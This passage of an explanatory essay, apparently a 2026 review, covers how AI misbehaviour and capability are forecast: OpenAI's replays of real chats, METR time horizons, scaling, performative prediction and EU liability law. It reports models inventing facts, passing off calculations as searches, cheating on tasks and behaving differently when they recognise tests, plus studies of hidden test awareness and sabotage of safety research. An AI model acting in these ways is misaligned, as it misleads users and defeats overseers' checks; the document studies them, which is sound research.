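| Hateful content | 25.1 | 39.0 | 17.9 |
| Made-up facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

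Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have worked about as well overall as using the replays. The replays were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misconduct, but their average logarithmic score was slightly worse because a very inaccurate forecast for made-up facts cancelled out a large gain on false claims about tools. With made-up facts excluded, the replays would have had the better average score. They were most useful when behaviour changed. They beat the old rate in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it changed less.

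Williams and colleagues corrected two mistakes after seeing the results, and both corrections made the replays look worse. One mistake was a typo that gave GPT-5.2's rate of made-up facts as 74 instead of 267.7.

### Where the replays fail

The worst forecast, for "calculator hacking", was too low by a factor of 21. Calculator hacking is when the model uses its web browser to do a sum and presents the result as if it had searched for it. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations using the same model. A faithful simulation should have reproduced the real rates of misconduct, but theirs didn't for several kinds. The choice of conversations mattered less, since the largest remaining error with a perfect simulation would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging, because developers can fix their simulation more easily than they can guess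 what users will ask next year. Williams and colleagues say they have already fixed what they suspect was the main problem, a difference between the software used for the replays and the software that serves real users.

Even a perfect simulation would not predict the rates for every week. They change while a model is in use, partly because OpenAI updates its instructions to the model, and these changes are typically larger than those from one model to the next.

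Replays could also reveal kinds of misconduct that nobody is looking for yet. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated search of the replays would have found it before that model's release. It was the only new kind of misconduct the team knew of in these releases, so the evidence is a single case.

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on the world. If an unreleased model could send real emails or change real files during a replay, it might do the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues use another language model to simulate the responses of files, websites and other tools. They tried this with about 120,000 records of coding agents used by OpenAI's staff. Another model was given real and simulated endings and had to identify the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time at first. After the simulator got extra help, such as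 the original conversation and a copy of the code, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

The reported accuracy can hide the grading model's errors, because that model produces both the forecast and the "real" rate. If it misses half of all false claims both in the replays and after release, the forecast will look perfect even though both rates are half what they should be. The grading model also detects some kinds of deception by reading the new model's reasoning, which will stop working if future models reason less openly.

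The results cover only part of ChatGPT's traffic, because the study left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. OpenAI also says the method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a disastrous failure happens once in ten million conversations, a million replays have only about a 10% chance of including it.

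### Replays for outsiders

Independent researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these chats with newer models. The predicted rates of misconduct were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when using recent private conversations. When the team used the WildChat replays to predict which of two models would have the lower rate of a given kind of misconduct, they were right 64% of the time.

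In Sheahan and Carroll (2026), *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, a companion study of five OpenAI models, 95% of the forecasts from WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. WildChat also triggered GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at close to the real rate, although the habit did not exist when people wrote those messages. The forecasts were much worse for six kinds of misconduct connected with agents, such as false claims about tools, because the old chats contain little work of that sort. (Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for these six. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold for a group of eight categories that includes all six, so they may have calculated the averages differently.)

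Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. Their ranking agreed almost perfectly with one from Petri, a tool from the AI company Anthropic in which one AI model stages difficult situations for another. Only 11 models appeared in both rankings, and an OpenAI model judged the WildChat replies, which could favour OpenAI's own models. The agreement is still surprising, because most WildChat conversations are short and ordinary, while Petri is meant to uncover serious misconduct. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary failures, such as made-up facts, may account for much of both rankings. If so, we can learn little about rarer dangers from either ranking.

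### When a model recognises a test

Replays also have the advantage of looking more like real use than specially written tests do. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 finished transcripts and asked whether each came from a test. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each kind of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replays. The traditional tests were recognisable mostly by their format, such as a request for a file called "solution.py".

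A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested during the task. Researchers can look for such thoughts in its written reasoning. In tests for deception and cheating, GPT-5.2 wrote in 1% to 27% of cases, depending on the test, that its alignment was probably being tested, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

A safety forecast based on tests could be much too low if the model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the tasks it takes to be real and 0.1% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 99% of tests, its misbehaviour rate in testing will be about 0.11%. If it mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests, its rate in real use will be about 0.96%, nearly nine times higher. Testing it on replays of real tasks would avoid this error if it also took 5% of the replays for tests. A forecast can also be too high,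 because a model may behave worse in a test if it concludes that its actions there have no consequences.

It is uncertain how much models change their behaviour when they recognise that they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and others in which it made little difference to their answers.

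A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it. Donnelly and colleagues describe results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested in 11.0% of tests, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 2.3%. But when testers asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% as tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Someone who read only the models' reasoning would have concluded that Opus 4.6 was less aware of being tested.

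Researchers hope to detect such silent recognition in a model's internal activity. To check whether current methods can do this, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They applied three families of methods to the model's internal activity from before the symbol appeared. None reliably predicted which answers would contain it.

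Even asking a model directly whether it is being tested gives results that depend on how the question is phrased. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) selected the most revealing questions for each of 12 models. With those questions, the models separated tests from real use with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model did better than its older ones. Questions chosen for one model sometimes worked badly on another.

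Li and colleagues also found that all the models they compared were more likely to classify a transcript as real use if a Claude model had written the replies in it. Regenerating up to the last nine messages did not remove this effect. The effect matters little when OpenAI replays its own models' conversations, but outsiders who replay old ChatGPT conversations with another company's model can't assume that it will classify them as real use.

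When a test involves the most serious kinds of misconduct, the task itself may reveal to the model that it is being tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, used a realistic copy of a coding tool, built on Petri, to test whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in an AI company. When the simulated work was ordinary programming, the models could barely distinguish it from real use, and the best was right 62% of the time. But they recognised many of the sabotage scenarios as tests, probably because few real users ask an AI model to help weaken its own tendency to protect itself.

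Souly and colleagues found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged some cases, but every one that people checked was a false alarm. This is some evidence that the models don't readily sabotage research, but weaker evidence about what they would do if they were confident that nobody was watching. Replaying ordinary conversations couldn't settle that either.

### What a model tends to do

An assessor that rates questions by the abilities they demand, such as ADeLe, relies on the assumption that more ability never hurts. But a model can have too much or too little of a tendency. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to tendencies, which it calls propensities. One of its examples is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance of $30 is worth the most on average, at $15.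 A very cautious model will take the $10 and a reckless one will gamble on the $500, so only a model between the two extremes will choose well.

Each question therefore has an ideal band, from a lower limit $l$ to an upper limit $u$. A model with propensity $\theta$ succeeds with probability

$$P = \frac{\sigma\big(k(\theta - l)\big)\,\sigma\big(k(u - \theta)\big)}{\sigma(kr)^2}, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

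Here $r$ is half the width of the band and $k$ sets how sharply success falls off at its edges. The first factor in the numerator is small when the model has too little of the propensity, and the second is small when it has too much. The denominator makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the band. In the example about money, the band for caution runs from −3 to 1. With $k$ = 1.65, a model at −1 always succeeds, a model at 1 succeeds about 54% of the time, and a very cautious model at 3 succeeds about 4% of the time. Without the upper limit, the formula becomes a standard one for abilities.

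Romero-Alvarado and colleagues had GPT-4.1 estimate the ideal bands for four propensities, including caution and the habit of answering questions beyond one's knowledge. They added these bands to ADeLe's 18 ratings and trained assessors for 12 models. In tests on six existing benchmarks, the bands made almost no difference for benchmarks included in the training data. For benchmarks left out of it, they raised the AUROC by 0.019 on average, a small but statistically significant improvement.

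The assessors predicted whether answers were correct, not whether they were harmful. Applying the approach to safety would mean measuring propensities such as deception and checking whether they stay the same across uses. These propensities may change, because most of the models shifted their behaviour in the intended direction when instructed to be, for example, more or less cautious. A propensity measured under one company's instructions may therefore poorly predict how the same model behaves under another's.

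### A cheating rate is not yet a forecast

Suppose a security company runs AI agents through 25 test scenarios that offer chances to cheat. One agent cheats in 4% of runs and another in 50%. The difference is a good reason to check the second agent's work more carefully, but a customer can't tell from these rates how often either agent will cheat on the customer's own tasks.

The average may hide where the failures are, as with the car that fails only in mountain fog. The first agent might always cheat in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, and a customer whose work resembles that scenario should then expect constant cheating. The rate in real use also depends on how many tasks allow cheating. If an agent cheats in half of the tasks that allow it, and only 2% of a company's tasks do, it will cheat in 1% of the company's tasks. It could cheat more often if it recognises the scenarios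 as tests and behaves better in them.

To turn such figures into a forecast, someone would have to predict how often an agent will cheat in a particular kind of real work, then count how often it does. OpenAI made and checked predictions like this for its 20 kinds of misconduct. Cheating is harder to count, because an agent that cheats successfully leaves work that looks finished.

### Attackers and new kinds of harm

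All these forecasts assume that future requests will resemble the ones already tested. Jones and colleagues drew their test queries and their "future" queries from the same source. When a request fails, real attackers can alter the wording that came closest to working and try again, and after a few rounds their requests may look nothing like the original sample. They can also tell each other what works. A forecast that the worst of 100,000 queries will succeed 2% of the time would then be far too low, even if it was correct for the queries it described. Developers can ask professional testers to attack a model in the same way before release. That shows which attacks are possible, but not how many people will find them.

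New abilities cause a similar problem without any attackers. If a company gives its model access to users' bank accounts for the first time, none of last year's conversations will contain a request to move money, so replaying them cannot show how often the model would send it to the wrong person. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence about such sudden changes. Testers can write transfer requests themselves, but they have to guess what users will ask for and how often. A limited release to a few thousand customers would supply real requests, though a mistake that happens once in a million transfers would probably not show up until many more people used the service.

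## How far can future systems and groups of interacting systems be predicted?

Any forecast for next year has to allow for requests, users and AI systems that don't exist yet. A taxi company with 500 self-driving cars, for example, wants to know how the fleet will perform next winter, after software updates, with new passengers and with other companies' cars on the road. In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues widen their definition of unpredictability to cover such questions.

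### Predicting from a history

The wider definition has the same form as the one for a single use, but the predictor now sees a history and forecasts a later result:

$$\mathbb{Q} = \min_{\hat p \,\in\, \mathcal{F}_b} \; \mathbb{E}_{H_{\leq t} \sim \mathcal{H}_{\leq t},\; v \sim p}\left[\, S\big(\hat p(V_{t+h} \mid H_{\leq t}),\, v\big)\right]$$

The history $H_{\leq t}$ records which tasks, systems and users were present up to time $t$, who used what, what the systems did and how good the outcomes were. $V_{t+h}$ is the validity of the outcome $h$ steps later. The average is over many possible histories, because the same fleet could have had different passengers and different chance events.

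Zhou and colleagues ask how likely a car is to succeed again if its past five trips all went well. Suppose 80% of the fleet's cars have good sensors and succeed on 95% of trips, while the other 20% have worn sensors and succeed on 50%. Without any history, the best forecast is that a car has an 86% chance of succeeding on its next trip. After five successes, the car almost certainly has good sensors, and the forecast rises to about 95%. If three of the five trips failed, the forecast is about 51%.

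A history of past trips is less useful for predicting trips further in the future. If good sensors have a 1% chance of wearing out on each trip and nobody replaces them, five recent successes justify forecasting only about a 66% chance of success 100 trips from now. The company could use old records to estimate the rate of wear, but not the effect of a new software version, because no car has driven with it.

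### From training loss to task scores

AI companies try to predict a new model's performance before they train it. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's *loss* falls smoothly as developers increase its size, training data and computing power. The loss is the model's average logarithmic score for predicting the next token of text, and lower is better. These regularities became known as scaling laws. In Kaplan's results, ten times as much computing power lowered the loss by about a tenth, so a company could train small models and use the trend to predict the loss of a much larger one.

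A company's customers care how well a model performs tasks rather than how low its loss is. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) call it paradoxical that a model's loss is predictable while its specific abilities are not. They think predictable loss encourages companies to build ever larger models, while unpredictable abilities make it hard to foresee what will happen when people use the models.

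Arithmetic explains part of the paradox. Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right, and its errors are independent. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes 1% of such tasks. At 90% per step it completes 12%, at 95% it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%. Steady progress on the steps therefore looks like a sudden jump in task scores. A forecaster who measures accuracy per step could anticipate the jump, but one who has only the task scores of small models sees results near zero.

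The loss also averages over all kinds of text, so it can fall without the model improving much on the few passages that matter for a particular task. In 2025, Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed earlier data on how task scores change with scale and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases.

Finally, loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. According to figures OpenAI published for its own models, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all of the progress in that time therefore came from later training and from teaching models to reason before they answer. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI used little test text and the models may divide text into tokens differently. Nobody could have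 predicted from the loss that models would improve as much on software tasks as Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. GPT-4 could complete tasks that take a programmer about four minutes, and GPT-5.2 could complete tasks that take about six hours.

### How long the task takes a person

Those task lengths come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on a set of tasks and had AI agents attempt the same ones. A model's 50% *time horizon* is the length of task at which it succeeds half of the time, measured by how long the task takes human experts, not the model.

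To find the horizon $T$, METR fits a logistic curve to the model's results. If $t$ is the time a task takes an expert, the chance of success is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 T - \log_2 t)}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls each time the task doubles in length. Lee gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. If we assume that $\beta$ is 0.6, a three-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, and the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(−1.2)), or 77%. For a 48-hour task it is 23%. But METR's confidence interval for this horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the forecast for the three-hour task could be anything from 61% to 94%.

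The interval is so wide because the model could do most of the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes 228 tasks, only 31 of which take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Even a precise horizon leaves much uncertainty about individual tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A forecaster who knows only a task's length would give each of these tasks roughly a 50% chance, for a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who also knew which group each task belonged to would score 0.083 or lower, so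 at least two-thirds of the first forecaster's error comes from ignorance about the tasks rather than from chance.

### Extending the line

METR found that the time horizons of the best models have grown exponentially, but the estimated rate depends on the starting date. The doubling time is 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. Extending each trend from there for one year gives horizons of about 19 hours, 37 hours and more than 90 hours, respectively.

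Measured horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task set, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Changes of this size affect the trend less, because horizons have grown by a factor of thousands since 2019. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

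Some corrections to METR's time horizons would change them in opposite directions. METR counts only successful human attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that including the failed ones would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that correcting for noise in the task lengths could lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

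The meaning of a doubling is also disputed. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Fithian's model also gave better forecasts on held-out data.

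### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that such tasks are too artificial, and the human sample too small and biased, to tell us much about the wider economy. METR partly agrees. It compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire could do in two hours, expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, and has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole.

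OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

If we put these figures into METR's formula and treat the typical tasks in the two groups as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the 50% horizon is about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling time of about five months, close to METR's trend. But the October horizon is less than a fifth of the 12 hours that METR measured for a public model in February. The rate of progress on tidy tasks seems to carry over to real work better than the length of the horizon does.

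This is a rough calculation from four numbers, and the results are less encouraging at higher reliability. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's 80% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed four times in five, grew far more slowly from June to October than popular extrapolations implied. The four numbers are consistent with this, because success fell less steeply with task length in October than in March. The 80% horizon may therefore not double when the 50% horizon does, which matters to anyone who needs reliable work.

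OpenAI's data also don't fit the simplest explanation of why long tasks are harder, which is that every hour of work carries the same risk of failure. If that were true, doubling a task's length would square the success rate, so 46% would fall to 21%, but the measured rate was 35%. Agents may recover from some mistakes, or some long tasks may be easy. Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

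In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but judgement lags behind. When models designed new tests for AI systems, METR's staff found none of the tests useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar gap at the research group Epoch AI, where six models tried the staff's own tasks and none met the standard expected of an employee.

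### How forecasters have done

People have also forecast the progress of AI as a whole, and some of their forecasts are now old enough to score. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on 421 people who predicted, around the start of 2025, where AI would stand at the end of that year. Most had worked in AI for five years or less, and half of the group expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030.

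| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
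| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good. Four of the five were too low, two of them only slightly, and only the Cybench forecast was off by as much as 20 points. Some forecasters had help because they answered after OpenAI's o3 had raised the scores to 24% on FrontierMath and 72% on SWE-bench Verified.

The forecasters did worse on the effects of AI outside the laboratory. They predicted about half the revenue the companies reached and more than three times the actual level of public concern. An outdated starting figure for revenue explains only some of the error. If the more optimistic forecasters had applied the threefold growth they assumed to the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, they would have predicted $19 billion.

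Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so these forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. The largest error was on weapons, the most dangerous of the three abilities, but three related questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill.

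Open Philanthropy found that earlier forecasts on the website Metaculus erred in a similar direction, underestimating progress on benchmarks. The forecasts overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of relevant publications, and showed no clear bias on economic questions. Zhou and colleagues expect long-term trends to be easier to see in large totals, such as the computing power or energy that all AI uses. Such totals do change smoothly, but forecasters can still misjudge how fast they change, as the Metaculus forecasts show.

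Single milestones are harder to date. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, a Forecasting Research Institute project, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. The median answer was 60%. Across all the panel's questions, about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even so, the great majority of forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence.

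Forecasters are also slow to notice when a trend changes. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, describes an 11-week METR investigation at Anthropic. It found that a combined index of the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Extending the old trend would have predicted only about half of the progress since then. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Outsiders had less chance of seeing it because the clearest evidence came from models that Anthropic had not released.

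Forecasts of time horizons have had the same problem. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a prediction that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours at the end of 2026, with 15 hours as a low estimate. By February 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours.

### Why forecasts for single systems don't add up

Suppose each of 100 cars has a 1% chance of breaking down on a given day. The average will be one breakdown a day, whatever the cause. If the breakdowns are independent, the chance of ten or more on the same day is less than one in a million. But if they all come from a faulty map that stops every car one day in 100, each car still has a 1% risk, and the whole fleet stops at once about three or four times a year. We can easily predict the average from the risk of each car, but not the worst day, which matters most to a city that relies on the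 fleet.

Here the cars share a cause but don't affect each other. When systems react to each other, even the average can change. In April 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were asking $1.7 million and $2.2 million for *The Making of a Fly*, a genetics textbook. Each evidently used a simple program to set its price. One charged 0.9983 times the other's price, to be slightly cheaper, while the other charged 1.270589 times the first one's.

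Each rule is perfectly predictable and gives a sensible result when the competitor's price stays fixed. Together they multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.268 in every round. At one round a day, the higher price grew almost elevenfold in ten days, to $23.7 million. Testing either program alone would not have revealed the problem, but anyone who knew both rules could have found it by multiplying the two factors.

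Today's AI agents don't follow a one-line rule, so multiplying won't work for them. A predictor could instead treat the group as the base system and learn from records of how groups have performed. *Predictable artificial intelligence* gives the example of a video-game developer who predicts the result of a match from the line-up of AI agents on each team. This is difficult because there are so many possible groups. Twenty agents can form 1,140 teams of three, and updating one agent makes the records of 171 of those teams out of date. METR's horizons are little help here because, according to a METR statement quoted by Witkin, none of the original tasks involved interacting with other autonomous agents.

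### Forecasts that change the outcome

The wider definition also leaves out the forecast's influence on the outcome. Suppose a tunnel gets a car to the airport on time in 95% of cases when it is otherwise empty and 45% when every car uses it. The success rate falls by half a percentage point for each additional 1% of cars that take the tunnel. An assessor trained on quiet days predicts a 95% chance of success, and all passengers see this forecast. If 95% of the cars take the tunnel as a result, the true rate falls to 47.5%.

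In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues called forecasts that influence what they predict *performative prediction*. They showed that a predictor can reach a stable forecast by repeatedly learning from the results of its last one, if people don't react too strongly and some other conditions hold. Suppose the share of cars that take a tunnel is always 95% minus half the published forecast, and each new forecast is the last observed share. If the first forecast is 95%, the next ones are 47.5%, 71%, 59% and 65%, and they eventually settle at 63.3%, which matches the share of cars that take the tunnel.

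If cars react more strongly to the forecast, there may be no correct forecast. For example, if every car takes the tunnel when the forecast is 60% or more, and none does otherwise, then a forecast of at least 60% leads to a success rate of 45% and a lower one leads to 95%, so any forecast is wrong.

When a forecast affects the outcome, proper scoring rules also no longer ensure that the accurate forecast scores best. In the example that settles down, the accurate forecast of 63.3% has an expected Brier score of 0.232. A forecast of 60% is inaccurate, because 65% of trips then succeed, but it scores slightly better, at 0.230. The lower forecast keeps some cars out of the tunnel, which makes the outcome a little more certain. The gain is tiny here, but a powerful predictor trained on such scores could learn to steer events instead of describing them. To remove this incentive, Bengio and colleagues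 propose training a predictor without rewarding it for the effects of its answers.

Published trends in AI can have a similar influence. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for the highest time horizons, and that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres in the hope of keeping METR's curve rising. Much of that spending would probably have happened without the chart, but any extra investment it attracted could help the trend continue.

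Competition can also raise models' measured horizons without raising their ability. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 the best models' horizons depended heavily on the 14 tasks that take people one to four hours. The topics of these tasks are public, so a company could train its models on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. The horizon would then stay on the predicted trend but become a worse guide to how well the models do other work.

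## Should predictability come before performance?

Zhou and colleagues argue that predictability should have priority over performance because AI needs it for trust, liability, control, alignment and safety. But predictability could be essential to all five without deserving that priority. To justify the priority, we would need to know that more predictability is usually worth the resulting loss in performance.

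### Trust, control, alignment and safety

Zhou and colleagues expect passengers to trust a self-driving car because they can judge from the weather and the road whether it will cope. This would help them trust the car neither too much nor too little. But people can trust a system without predicting individual results. Airline passengers don't know which flight will crash, and they board because so few do. Predictability isn't sufficient for trust either, since passengers shouldn't trust a car that they can predict will crash. Zhou and colleagues quote a definition of trust that includes competence and reliability as well as predictability.

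Control means being able to stop a system, reject its decisions or correct what it does. If a person has to take over, predictability is close to necessary. A driver who needs ten seconds to take over a car travelling at 30 metres per second must learn about a fog bank at least 300 metres before reaching it. Without that warning, having a human at the wheel may provide only a false sense of security. Other kinds of control need no forecast. For example, a spending limit on an AI agent works even if nobody foresaw what the agent would try to buy.

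The example for alignment is a passenger who asks for the shortest way home but would feel sick on the winding road. Zhou and colleagues argued in an earlier preprint that serving people's desires, interests or values requires anticipating their future wellbeing. But this example is about the car's ability to anticipate the passenger, while predictability is about people's ability to anticipate the car. A car that always takes the winding road is easy to predict but badly aligned. Predictability still helps, because a predictor that has information about the passenger's motion sickness can give a warning before the trip.

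The case for predictability is strongest for safety. People can use a dangerous system safely if they know when it is dangerous and don't use it then. Zhou and colleagues add that users should also refuse a car's route if the estimate of its risk is very uncertain. But engineers can make a car safer without predicting anything, for instance by limiting it to walking pace. Rarely causing harm is also a kind of performance, because harm is one of the indicators people use to judge validity.

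### Foreseeable harm and the law

Under ordinary negligence rules, a company is liable for harm it could reasonably have foreseen and avoided. Zhou and colleagues suggest asking whether any available and conceivable diligent method could have predicted the harm, whether or not the designers predicted it.

Systems that keep learning make harm difficult to foresee. Suppose a self-driving car learns from its passengers to take bends faster, and crashes on a wet road two years after it was sold. If no reasonable manufacturer could have foreseen the crash, an injured passenger may get nothing under negligence rules. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) reports that the European Parliament pointed to this kind of gap in 2017. A proposed AI Liability Directive was expected to fill it, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

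Under the revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, liability largely doesn't depend on whether the manufacturer foresaw the harm. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date, including software and AI systems. As Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains, a claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after deployment. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

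Manufacturers normally have a defence if a defect arose after the sale. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) notes that they lose this defence if the defect comes from software, updates or missing safety updates within their control. The passenger in the example would therefore have to show that the car was unsafe, but not that anyone could have predicted the crash.

Foreseeability still matters under the directive, because a manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Member states may restrict this "development risks" defence under strict conditions. The defence resembles the test that Zhou and colleagues suggest, because it depends on what could have been discovered and not on what the company knew. It would be harder to use if a well-known assessor could have revealed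 the defect.

The directive also covers only individuals, and only for certain kinds of damage, such as injury, damaged property and lost data. A company that loses money because of an AI agent's mistake would usually have to rely on contract or negligence law, where the outcome can still depend on whether the loss was foreseeable.

The new rules are not yet in place everywhere. As of 4 December, Ireland had not published a draft law, although its government expected to meet the deadline, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The UK's Law Commission is consulting until January 2027 on a similar proposal to treat software as a product.

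Liability therefore doesn't always require predictability. Under the directive, a manufacturer pays for a defect whether or not it foresaw the harm, which gives it a reason to predict crashes and prevent them. Under the preamble, a manufacturer can't escape liability simply by listing everything that might go wrong, so publishing the conditions in which the car fails would not be enough.

### The accurate entrant and the predictable one

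To avoid favouring systems that always fail, Zhou and colleagues propose plotting accuracy against predictability and looking for the Pareto frontier. In their example, from the Animal-AI Olympics, Sparklemotion was more accurate and Juohmaru was much more predictable. The paper gives no scores for either, but the two had similar success rates on simple retrieval tasks, so the difference in accuracy presumably comes from other tasks. Because each entrant beats the other on one measure, a Pareto chart can't show that Juohmaru is preferable, although Zhou and colleagues suggest it could. The chart can only rule out an entrant if another is at least as good on both measures and better on one. It wouldn't even rule out a system that always fails, unless a more successful system were just as predictable.

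To choose between systems on the frontier, users need to know what failures and refusals cost them. Suppose two self-driving cars differ as the two entrants do. The predictable car succeeds on 60% of trips, and its owner knows which ones and refuses the rest. The erratic car succeeds on 90% of trips, and nobody can tell which. A successful trip is worth €10, a refused trip costs €2 in inconvenience, and a failed trip costs $F$ euros. The average values per trip are

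$$\text{predictable: } 0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 2 = 5.2 \qquad \text{erratic: } 0.9 \times 10 - 0.1F = 9 - 0.1F$$

The cars are equally good when a failure costs €38. The erratic car is probably better if a failure only means arriving late, but the predictable car is much better if it means a crash. Someone with both cars can take the predictable one where it works, and use the erratic one for other trips when that is better than not going.

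| Cost of a failed trip | Predictable car | Erratic car on every trip | Both cars |
|---|---|---|---|
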